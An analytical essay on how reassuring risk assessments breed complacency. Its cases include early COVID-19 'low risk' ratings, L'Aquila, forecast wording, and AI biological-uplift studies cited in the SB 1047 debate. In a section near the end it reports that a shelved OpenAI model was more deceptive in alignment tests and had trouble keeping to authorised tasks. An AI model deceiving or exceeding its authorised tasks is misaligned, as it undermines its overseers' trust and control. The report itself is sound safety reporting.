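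Ginsburg pointed out that opponents can argue against such a law whatever its results, saying that too little discrimination remains to justify it if it works, or that it is useless if it fails. But the umbrella comparison assumes that it is still raining, and someone who carried an umbrella every day during a drought could credit the umbrella for keeping them dry. Ginsburg therefore needed evidence that officials were still trying to discriminate.

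The Justice Department objected to 490 proposed voting changes between 1965 and 1982 and to 626 between 1982 and 2004, or between 28 and 29 a year in both periods. In 2008 the city of Calera in Shelby County, Alabama, briefly showed what could happen without preclearance. The city wanted to eliminate its only majority-black district. The department objected, but the city held the election anyway, and the district's black councilman lost.

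The majority's decision was narrower than the umbrella remark suggests. Consovoy and McCarthy's article *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) notes that the Court did not decide whether preclearance itself was still constitutional. Someone can accept that a precaution works and still object that an outdated rule applies it to the wrong places. Ginsburg answered that Congress had recent evidence about the places the formula covered, but the objection is still more than a failure to see that the precaution was working.

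AI developers can collect the same kinds of evidence. They can count the dangerous requests that a filter blocks, as the Justice Department counted its objections, and they can test a model with its safeguards removed to estimate the risk without them. If the model still can't help with a dangerous task, the filter for that task may be unnecessary. But no comparison like the one with Italy is possible for extinction, because nobody can compare a world that took precautions with one that didn't.

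### How to word a forecast

A forecaster can make the mayor's mistake less likely by stating the assumption in the same sentence as the number, since people who quote the number may leave out a footnote. For example, the forecaster could write, "We estimate a 1% chance of disaster if companies continue their current safety tests and a 5% chance if they stop." A second sentence could give the forecaster's estimate that the tests are 90% likely to continue, which makes the overall forecast 1.4%. Anyone considering whether to abolish the tests should compare the 1% with the 5%.

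Forecasts of the risk "if" precautions continue can also make precautions look harmful. Suppose AI is equally likely to be mild, with a 0.5% risk without precautions, or dangerous, with a 9.5% risk. Precautions remove 80% of the risk in either case, lowering the average from 5% to 1%. Now suppose governments will learn which case is true and drop the precautions only if AI is mild. A forecaster could then correctly say that the risk is 0.5% if governments drop precautions and 1.9% if they keep them. Precautions would appear to increase the risk, even though governments keep them because the risk is high.

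To measure the effect of a policy, an organiser should therefore ask what would happen if something unrelated to the danger, such as a coin toss or a court ruling on procedure, removed the precaution. The organiser should also ask about each expensive precaution separately, because a forecast that assumes every safeguard is gone is little help in estimating the effect of dropping one of several that overlap.

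The statement should also list the developments that would make it out of date. The experts' 0.3% baseline for an epidemic would have been harder to misuse if it had come with a warning to revise it once AI matched the top virologists. Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues similarly urged that forecasting tournaments move "from prediction to preemption" by rewarding people who identify early signs of danger. They added that such signs help only if they suggest ways to reduce the risk.

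## Reassuring official risk assessments early in the COVID-19 pandemic

In January 2020, European, American and British health agencies all used the word "low" to describe the risk from a new coronavirus. By the end of March, governments across Europe and in most US states had ordered people to stay at home. These early reassurances are unusually well documented for ones that preceded a disaster, because the agencies dated and published their assessments and a British public inquiry later questioned the people who used them. The agencies were mostly right about the risk on the day they wrote, but ministers and the public also needed to know what the risk would be in March.

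### What "low" meant

According to a summary by European Sources Online, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which advises EU governments, judged on 9 January 2020 that the likelihood of the disease reaching the EU was "low, but cannot be excluded". Its reasons were that there were no known cases outside China and no sign that people were infecting one another, but both were out of date within two weeks. ECDC's *Risk assessment* (2020), published on 22 January, called further global spread "likely" and the potential impact "high". It still rated the chance that a case reported in the EU would infect others there as "low", provided that hospitals and others followed proper infection control.

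Four days later, ECDC's *Outbreak of acute respiratory syndrome associated with a novel coronavirus, Wuhan, China* (2020) added that the risk of spread in the community was "very high" if a country found an imported case late and had not applied infection control. ECDC had therefore published the risk both with and without mitigation. A health minister who remembered only the "low" rating would have missed that it depended on finding cases early, which required testing.

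ECDC's *Outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)* (2020), dated 14 February, still rated the risk to people in the EU and Britain as "currently low". Six days later a doctor in Codogno, in northern Italy, tested a pneumonia patient who had not been to China, although the official rules did not call for a test. The result was positive, and investigators found that the virus had been spreading in the region for weeks. ECDC had warned in January about this kind of late detection. On 2 March the agency raised its rating to "moderate to high".

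When American officials called the risk low, they were usually describing the current risk. After the first US case, in Washington state, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told reporters that the risk to the public "remains low at this time", according to a CDC transcript. On 27 January, she said that the virus "is not spreading in the community" and that "for that reason" the immediate risk was low (Schumaker, 2020, *New coronavirus 'not spreading' in the US, CDC says*).

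There was little evidence for that reason. Axios' *Americans still have low risk of coronavirus infection, CDC says* (2020) reported five confirmed cases that day and 110 people under investigation in 26 states. The CDC was then recommending tests mainly for people with symptoms who had been to the affected part of China or near a known case, so testing was unlikely to find the virus in anyone else.

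The next day the CDC's director, Robert Redfield, also spoke of the "immediate health risk", in a statement that Roll Call's *Coronavirus transmission* (2020) quotes in full. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Officials say most Americans not at risk of coronavirus* (2020) covered the same officials but left the word "immediate" out of its headline, and told readers that the outbreak was not a threat to the average American. The health secretary, Alex Azar, had encouraged this reading. He called the virus a potentially very serious threat but said that Americans "should not worry for their own safety", which many people would take as advice for the coming months.

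On 25 February, when the United States had detected 14 cases, not counting those among Americans brought home from abroad, Azar repeated that the immediate risk was low. He warned that this "has the potential to change quickly", according to a transcript by Rev (2020). The same day, Messonnier told reporters that spread within the country was a matter of when, not if, and that disruption to daily life might be severe. As late as 3 March, ContagionLive's *CDC Prepares For Local US Coronavirus Transmission* (2020) described the CDC as preparing the country for widespread infection while still calling the present risk low. A low present risk was consistent with an expectation of wider spread, but someone who heard only one of these messages would have had a very different idea of what to do from someone who heard only the other.

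British officials combined the rating with an assurance about readiness. After the government's emergency committee, COBR, first met about the virus, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, wrote in *CMO for England statement on the Wuhan novel coronavirus* that the risk to the public "remains low" and that the UK was "well prepared". The statement, which the Health Foundation's *Government holds first COBR meeting on 2019-nCoV* (2020) dates to 24 January, also warned that there might well be cases in the UK at some stage.

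Six days later, the UK risk level rose from "low to moderate" on the advice of Whitty, Atherton and colleagues (2020) in *Statement from the 4 UK Chief Medical Officers on novel coronavirus*. They did not think the risk to individuals had changed, but said that "government should plan for all eventualities". "Moderate" was therefore an instruction to officials to prepare. The next day, however, the head of Public Health England, Selbie (2020), wrote in *Duncan Selbie's Friday Message* that the medical officers had raised "the risk to the public". By 13 February, a notice from the agency, reposted in University of Wolverhampton's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), rated the risk to the public as moderate and the risk to individuals as low. Because the public consists of individuals, these ratings made sense only to readers who knew that the first was for planning and the second described the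 risk that week.

These ratings were based on very few tests. Shropshire Council's *News from our partners* (2020) relayed the national total of 416 completed tests by 4 February, two of them positive. This was one test for every 160,000 people. Geneticists later traced the British epidemic to more than a thousand separate introductions of the virus, most from Spain, France and Italy, where few people had been looking for it in early February.

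A rating of the current risk is a poor guide to an epidemic's future because infections multiply. If 1,000 people in Britain had caught the virus and the total doubled every three days, roughly the pace scientists later estimated for early March, about a million people would have caught it 30 days later.

| Day | People infected so far | Share of 67 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
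| 15 | 32,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 1 in 65 |

An official who called the risk low on day 0 would be right, but anyone who cancelled an order for test kits because of that assessment would regret it within a month.

### What the British inquiry blamed for the delay

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the United Kingdom's public inquiry into the pandemic, concluded in her *Module 2 Report* of November 2025 that all four of the country's governments did "too little, too late". She called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that the governments had failed to appreciate the threat, "relying in part on misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared".

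The assurances Hallett criticised there were about readiness. The risk ratings are harder to blame, because Britain's medical officers had raised theirs specifically to get the government to plan, and the lost month came after that. She also found that all four governments knew the reasonable worst case, in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus and very many would die. If neither the higher rating nor this scenario made them act faster, it is doubtful that a rating of "moderate" instead of "low" on 24 January would have.

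The rating may still have had some influence later in February. On the 21st, a group of scientists advising the government on respiratory viruses kept it at "moderate". One of them, the epidemiologist John Edmunds, had trouble with the telephone link and said afterwards that he thought the rating should be high. The medical officers did not raise it to "high" until 12 March.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found several other causes of delay. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* first lists limited testing and weak surveillance, which kept decision-makers from seeing how far the virus had spread. Misleading assurances from the health department then "compounded" the problem. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also relied too much on London to lead. The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a COBR meeting until 2 March.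 The inquiry attributed this partly to his optimism that the outbreak would come to little and partly to his other priorities. The BBC notes that the inquiry's first report had already found that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic.

Scientific advice caused some of the delay in March, even though the advisers expected a large epidemic. Until 14 and 15 March, Whitty and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, advised delaying restrictions until closer to the peak of infections, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. They feared that people would tire of restrictions that began too early, and had not realised that hospitals were likely to be overwhelmed before the peak.

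Most of the evidence that reassurance misled people inside government concerns the health secretary, Matt Hancock. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the finding that Hancock told the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office that his department was managing the crisis effectively, when it was under severe pressure. These assurances "obscured the reality and the need for more action". Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, described a pattern of hearing that something was absolutely fine and then discovering that it was very far from fine. Hancock denied misleading anyone, and the witnesses against him had their own reputations to protect. Concerns about him began to emerge only in April, so they explain less about February than about later events.

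Hallett's best-known figure comes from modelling, which suggests that England would have had 48% fewer deaths in the first wave, or about 23,000 fewer, if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier. The figure estimates the effect of the lockdown's timing, not the harm done by reassuring assessments. In the week before the lockdown, official advisers were no longer calling the risk low, and the governments had clear advice that inaction would lead to an unacceptable number of deaths. Any of those deaths could be attributed to the January ratings only if a higher rating would have brought the decision forward, and the inquiry did not try to show that.

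### Fox News and President Bolsonaro

Two studies of less cautious speakers measured how reassurance affected the public. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Aakaash Rao, Christopher Roth and David Yanagizawa-Drott compared the audiences of two programmes on Fox News, an American channel with a mostly conservative audience. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February. Sean Hannity played down the danger for much of that month and did not fully change his tone until mid-March. Because the two hosts had similar politics and shared a channel, comparing their audiences avoids many of the differences between, say, Fox viewers and readers of *The New York Times*.

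The researchers surveyed about a thousand Fox viewers aged 55 or over and asked when they first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling travel. Hannity's viewers did so about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. They also found that counties where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's, a typical amount of variation between counties, had about 30% more cases in mid-March and over 20% more deaths two weeks later.

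Counties that preferred Hannity might have had more deaths for other reasons, so the researchers used the time of sunset. People tend to turn on the television after dark, and the programmes aired an hour apart, so the time of sunset affects which one gets more viewers but should have nothing to do with the virus. This method also linked Hannity's programme to more cases and deaths. The gap in cases began to close after he changed his tone.

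A few days' delay could matter a lot while infections were doubling every three days. But the survey relied on people's memories, and the county figures compare Hannity's reassurance with Carlson's warnings, which must account for some of the difference. The study therefore doesn't show how much harm Hannity's reassurance did compared with saying nothing. His reassurance also gave viewers no physical protection, unlike the masks in the studies where people moved closer to one another.

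Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata studied how Brazilians behaved after President Jair Bolsonaro played down the pandemic. On 15 March 2020, when health officials were advising people to avoid gatherings, he joined a crowd of supporters. On 24 March he said on television that for someone like him the disease would be no more than a "little flu". The researchers used location data from about 60 million mobile phones to compare places where he had won many votes in 2018 with places where he had won few. After these events, people in his strongholds stayed at home less, relative to people elsewhere. The two groups of places had not been diverging beforehand. Card payments in shops also rose in his strongholds, but online payments did not, as one would expect if more people were going out.

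The method measures differences between places, so it misses any effect that Bolsonaro had on the whole country. He was also urging people to go back to work. Supporters may have gone out because they thought the virus was harmless or to show loyalty, and phone records can't show which. Both studies are good evidence that a trusted person can make people less careful by playing down a danger, but weaker evidence about the effect of a public agency that calls a risk "currently low" and lists its reasons for doubt.

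### People who stayed at home without orders

Many people became more careful before any government told them to. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, used phone data on visits to more than two million American businesses in the spring of 2020. They compared neighbouring areas where only one local government had ordered people to stay at home. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and the orders accounted for only 7. The decline started before the orders and was steeper where more people had died nearby.

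Most Americans were evidently still able to react after two months of hearing that the risk was low. They saw deaths in the news and decided for themselves to stay away from shops. This limits how much lasting harm the early ratings could have done to public behaviour.

The correction came late, though. People who die of COVID-19 typically do so about three weeks after catching it. If infections double every three days, they double seven times in those three weeks, so they are 128 times higher by the time the first deaths frighten people. A reassurance can therefore do serious harm even if it delays precautions only until the evidence is visible.

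### Whether the early assessments were reasonable

The agencies have a good defence. The CDC had dealt with two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, and neither had spread widely in the United States. In 2009, British officials planned for as many as 65,000 deaths from swine flu in a reasonable worst case, but only 457 people died. An official who had announced a high risk in January 2020, with no known case in the country, would have been guessing. Closing schools on that basis would have been a mistake, even though a disaster followed.

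Later research also supports Messonnier's statement about the risk at the time. A CDC team reported in May 2020 that the virus had probably begun to spread in American communities in late January or early February, with only limited spread before the end of February. An ordinary American therefore had a tiny chance of catching it on 27 January.

The agencies also stated their doubts openly. ECDC's *Cluster of pneumonia cases caused by a novel coronavirus, Wuhan, China* (2020) stated in mid-January that there was "no knowledge on the transmission mode". The assessment of 26 January warned of "considerable uncertainties", and even a local repost, Safe Communities Portugal's *Risk assessment issued by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control*, included that phrase in its opening sentence.

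Officials' failure to assume from the start that people without symptoms could pass on the virus is harder to defend. Hancock told the inquiry that they should have done so. According to ITV News' *What we learned from Matt Hancock's day at the Covid Inquiry* (2023), he called his failure to overrule scientists on this his "single greatest regret". If infected people feel well, testing only those who are ill will miss cases, and a low count is much weaker evidence of the true number. Hancock had an interest in blaming the scientists, but his point is sound, because officials could have allowed for symptomless spread without proof of it when they judged how much to infer from a handful of positive tests.

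Acting on the ratings was complacent for some precautions but not for others. Under the earlier test for complacency, an estimate must cover the period in which the precaution would protect people. "Low at this time" was a fair reason not to close restaurants in January, since a government could close them later, but it didn't justify delays in buying protective equipment or expanding laboratories. Those preparations take weeks and protect people against the risk at the end of those weeks. They were also cheap compared with a lockdown. Hallett's criticism of February is strongest on this kind of preparation.

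### The L'Aquila earthquake

An Italian case shows more directly how reassurance can change what people do. In early 2009, months of small tremors alarmed people in L'Aquila, and a local technician was predicting a large earthquake. On 31 March the government sent a group of experts to assess the danger. Before they met, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed with the suggestion that people relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

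Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely. If anything, the tremors raise its probability for a while, although it usually remains very low. It would have been accurate to say that a major earthquake was improbable but nobody could rule it out, and that many of the old buildings were unsafe. The experts had said something close to this in their meeting, but residents mainly heard De Bernardinis.

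Many families in L'Aquila customarily left the house after a tremor and spent the night outdoors. Two tremors struck in the hours before the main earthquake, and relatives of some victims testified that the family had stayed inside because of what officials had told them. The COVID-19 ratings lack this kind of evidence, which identifies a precaution, people who normally took it and the statement that led them to stop. However, the L'Aquila testimony comes from grieving relatives recalling their reasons after the event.

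In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. Prosecutors replied that the defendants were charged with carelessly assessing and communicating the risk. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists but upheld part of De Bernardinis's conviction and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in 2015. The rulings distinguished the experts' defensible opinion that a large earthquake was unlikely from an official's advice to relax, which had no scientific basis.

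### What carries over to AI forecasts

People can confuse present and future risk in AI forecasts in the same way. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, so a minister who quotes only the first figure repeats a headline writer's mistake with "immediate health risk". The mistake is easier to spot when a forecast gives a date than when it just says "low". Some precautions against AI, such as research on controlling advanced systems and training government inspectors, take years to prepare, as with laboratories and test kits. Because of that lead time, a low risk this year is not a good reason to postpone them.

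Forecasts about AI can also go out of date as quickly as ECDC's did in January 2020. New cases forced ECDC to revise its rating several times in eight weeks, whereas a government can keep quoting the XPT's 2022 figures without similar pressure to stop.

Assurances of readiness may deserve more suspicion than estimates of risk. Hallett blamed the slow response more on the claim that Britain was well prepared than on the word "low". The equivalent for AI is a promise by a company or agency to notice dangerous behaviour in time and stop it. Ministers can test such a promise through exercises and outside inspection before they rely on it, which nobody can do with a forecast for 2100.

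Americans corrected their own behaviour within weeks because they could see people dying nearby and could protect themselves by staying at home. Of the comparisons between the pandemic and AI, this reassuring one fits worst. Smaller AI accidents might alert people in a similar way, but ordinary people would have no similar way to protect themselves. The Fox News and Bolsonaro studies provide little evidence about AI for the same reason. They measured people's decisions about their own safety, whereas the people who could relax precautions on AI are mostly managers and officials deciding about everyone else's.

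Health officials could also have learned more within days by testing more people. A government cannot settle a dispute about AI extinction with a similar test, so it has less excuse than health agencies had in January 2020 for treating a low risk estimate as an empirical finding.

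## Developer assurances and findings of no meaningful uplift

Researchers can test whether an AI system helps people do something dangerous, though no experiment can test a forecast of extinction. In an uplift study, they randomly assign people to do the same task with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. If the group with the AI system does clearly better, the system provides uplift.

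Most published uplift studies concern biological weapons. Officials and companies can use a finding of no uplift to argue against new rules, reasoning that AI adds no risk because people did no better with it, and that there is therefore nothing to regulate. Either inference can be wrong, because a small study can miss real uplift, and lawmakers may intend a rule for later models that nobody has tested yet.

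### Studies of written plans

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published an early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which compared 12 teams of three people. Each team played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, while eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Experts scored how workable the plans were, from 1 to 9. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No plan reached the satisfactory range, which began at 7.

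The study had so few teams that its scores are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of about 0.8. Even a 0.8-point rise would have left the average plan badly flawed, so the study is fair evidence that these models did not make amateurs into competent planners. But one of the models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The result therefore partly reflects the safeguards, and it can't show what would happen if a developer removed them.

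The second study avoided this problem for half of its participants. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. The biologists in the AI group used a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the accuracy of written answers out of 10. The average score with GPT-4 was higher by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift".

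Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on whether OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared the groups on many measures and tasks. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely it is that one will look impressive by chance, so they usually demand stronger evidence from each. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without this correction. The correction guards against false alarms, but OpenAI noted that in a test for danger, missing a real effect can do far more harm than a false alarm.

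In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) warned that RAND and OpenAI might have overstated their results. RAND tested planning and OpenAI tested access to information, but neither tested whether anyone could make a weapon. Walsh also noted that with many more participants, the same differences in scores could have been statistically significant.

By the end of 2024 there was still little other evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that current language models posed no immediate biological risk. One earlier study had reported that chatbots would make dangerous biology widely accessible, but it had not compared them with an internet search. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving the number of participants. Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only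 one obstacle, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

Some of the reviewers worked for the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in lighter rules, but others came from universities and an independent research institute. The reviewers wrote that dismissing the possibility of AI-related biological harm "would be irresponsible", and they did not claim that future models would be safe.

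### A laboratory trial

Practical skill was the main thing these studies left untested. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested it with 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the steps of building a virus, using low-risk materials. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

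Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The trial also gave signs of a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing human cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

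Participants' reports help explain why AI did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle equipment. The models often gave wrong answers on one core task, and a beginner may not notice such errors. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

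### How forecasters reacted to the trial

The trial is unusual because Parry and colleagues also measured how reassuring it was by surveying superforecasters and experts before and after the result. Beforehand, the median respondent expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest to the actual result, expecting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%.

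The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey's summary says that most forecasters slightly reduced their estimates, but the survey's counts show that only 26 of the 65 did, while 30 made no change and 9 raised theirs.

This directly measures a finding making people less worried, although the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may account for part of the change. A somewhat lower estimate was reasonable and does not look like complacency, because they had expected AI to more than double the success rate and it apparently did not. They still expected the success rate with AI to rise to 11% if someone repeated the trial in 2030. When asked to imagine a future trial in which half of the participants succeeded, they put the yearly risk of an outbreak at 1.3%. The respondents were not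 asked whether they would drop any precautions.

### What a null result can show

A finding of no significant difference, called a *null result*, is strong evidence against meaningful uplift only if the study would probably have detected a difference that mattered. The table shows how often a standard test would detect various amounts of uplift if 5% of people succeed at a task without AI.

| True success rate with AI | 50 people per group | 75 per group | 150 per group | 435 per group |
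|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 21% | 38% | 80% |
| 15% | 38% | 53% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 25% | 81% | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a study with 50 people per group would miss the increase about five times out of six, though it would usually detect a rise to 25%. A null result from such a study is therefore good evidence against very large uplift but almost no evidence against a doubling.

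Researchers can improve their chance of detecting uplift without recruiting more people if they accept more false alarms. The usual test is for a difference in either direction, with a 5% false alarm rate. A test only for uplift, with a 20% false alarm rate, would detect the doubling in 54% of studies with 50 people per group. That standard would be too lax for approving a medicine, but it is sensible for deciding whether to run a larger study.

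Active Site planned its trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because far fewer succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the data suggest "with some confidence" that AI had no large effect, and that measuring a small one would require a larger trial.

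By a standard calculation from the published counts, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher than without it. The trial therefore ruled out gains larger than 7 points, but not smaller ones. Whether a 7-point gain would matter depends on how many people might try to cause harm and what else could stop them.

Before helping to publish the trial, Righetti (2025) made a rough estimate of the risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, this might raise the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The plausible range for the 1% figure is wide, from 0.15%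 to 13%. The corresponding median estimates from eleven outside reviewers were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%.

The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of that 10-point threshold, since its tasks were easier than making influenza and the gain was probably below 7 points. But if the extra risk is proportional to the uplift, a gain of 5 points would still mean 6,000 more expected deaths a year, and the trial could easily have missed a gain that small. Real attackers might also have more than eight weeks, or more training than a typical undergraduate.

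### How quickly the results age

A null result is also weak evidence about later models. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and policymakers were still citing its study a year later. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), recalls that companies launched four new leading models during the trial. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results six months after it ended.

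Reassuring results become less reliable with age than worrying ones do, because a more capable successor may provide dangerous uplift even if the tested model did not. If the tested model did, its successor probably will too, unless the developer adds safeguards.

By 2026 the evidence on newer models was mixed but more worrying. Novices who used language models answered written biology problems about four times as accurately as novices who had only the internet. Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs averaged 0.64 in a planning exercise with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders did not judge even the best plans fully workable. Neither result shows that AI would help people in a laboratory, but no published trial had tested the newest models there or given AI to experienced biologists doing laboratory work.

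RAND's 2024 study had been the most widely cited reassurance, but RAND also published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which argues the opposite. The paper disputes the idea that attackers need skills that can't be put into words, and warns that flawed assessments "may create a false sense of security". Its evidence comes from historical cases and conversations with three models from 2024. The conversations show that the models could give accurate instructions, but only a trial like Active Site's can show whether a novice could follow them.

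Trials are slow but affordable for large AI companies. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem, which it cannot do once it has published the model's weights.

### Null findings in the case for lighter rules

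Whether to let companies publish model weights was one of the first questions on which officials cited this research. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them (NTIA fact sheet, 2024). The *Public Safety* chapter of its report states that no model at the time, open or closed, offered uplift for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons compared with information on the internet.

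That claim goes well beyond RAND's finding, which concerned two models and one type of planning. NTIA cites RAND repeatedly in the chapter, but its footnote to this claim gives only a possible counterexample, Google's protein-prediction system AlphaFold. Elsewhere in the chapter, NTIA is more careful, calling the added risk unclear, asking for more research, and warning that future models may be more dangerous.

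A week later, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. She told the bill's author that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited NTIA's advice against restricting open models, and that advice had drawn on RAND.

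Others made similar points. A coalition letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) called the weapons risks "speculative". Another letter from the House Science Committee Democrats to the speaker of the California Assembly objected to a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. OpenAI also opposed the bill and said it shared Lofgren's concerns, but it quoted her only on companies leaving California, not about uplift.

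These documents show that opponents of the bill argued that the evidence of danger was weak, but not that this argument decided the outcome. Lofgren also objected that standards for testing models did not yet exist, that the bill would discourage open models, and that it neglected present harms such as discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He might well have vetoed it without any uplift study.

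There is a good case that the opponents used the findings properly. A government should have evidence of harm before it restricts what people may publish, and the best studies had found little. Biological attacks have also been rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and most of the 36 killed nobody. Even the much stronger models of 2025 did not produce a large effect in Active Site's laboratory, so anyone who doubted in 2024 that chatbots would soon enable novices to make weapons was probably right about the next year.

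Not all the opponents wanted fewer precautions. The letter to the speaker recommended federal controls on the physical tools that people need to make weapons. Peppin and colleagues similarly advised focusing on specialised biological AI tools and the whole process of making a weapon. If an attacker's main obstacle is the laboratory, rules about materials and equipment may prevent more harm than rules about chatbots.

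The case is weaker for future models. Lawmakers wrote SB 1047 for systems more powerful than those RAND and OpenAI had tested, and both organisations had warned that later models might be different. Waiting for evidence is also riskier for open-weight models than for others, because nobody can recall released weights, as NTIA's report acknowledged. If monitoring showed that a released open-weight model was causing problems, the government could restrict only later releases.

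A later analysis by the California State Assembly quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s description of this dilemma, in which early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. An uplift study can't show which mistake is worse. It could support a law that requires testing and imposes costly safeguards only if the tests reveal danger, but it is a poor reason to have no testing.

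### When companies tightened precautions

Companies have sometimes added precautions without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against its use to develop biological and similar weapons, including conversation filters and tighter security for the model's weights. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures under its own policy, but added them because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

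This was the opposite of arguing that safeguards are unnecessary without proven uplift. Active Site's trial, which began the following month, included Claude Opus 4 without its filters and found no large benefit to novices. The safeguards may therefore have been stricter than necessary at first, and filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. But Anthropic could not have known the trial's result in May, and METR points out that companies need months to develop good filters. A company that waits for a trial to show danger may have to delay its models or release them unprotected.

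OpenAI went further with a different type of risk. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

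Shelving a nearly finished model costs a company revenue and gives its rivals time, so this is strong evidence that developers do not always treat testing as a formality. But OpenAI was responding to a bad result, and a company that stops releases that fail its tests could still become complacent by reading too much into a pass. Outsiders learn of a shelved model only if the company or its staff disclose it, so nobody can count how often managers have released models despite similar doubts.

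### Who checks a developer's assurance

An organisation's assurances can differ widely from the views of its own engineers, as they did with NASA's space shuttle. In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

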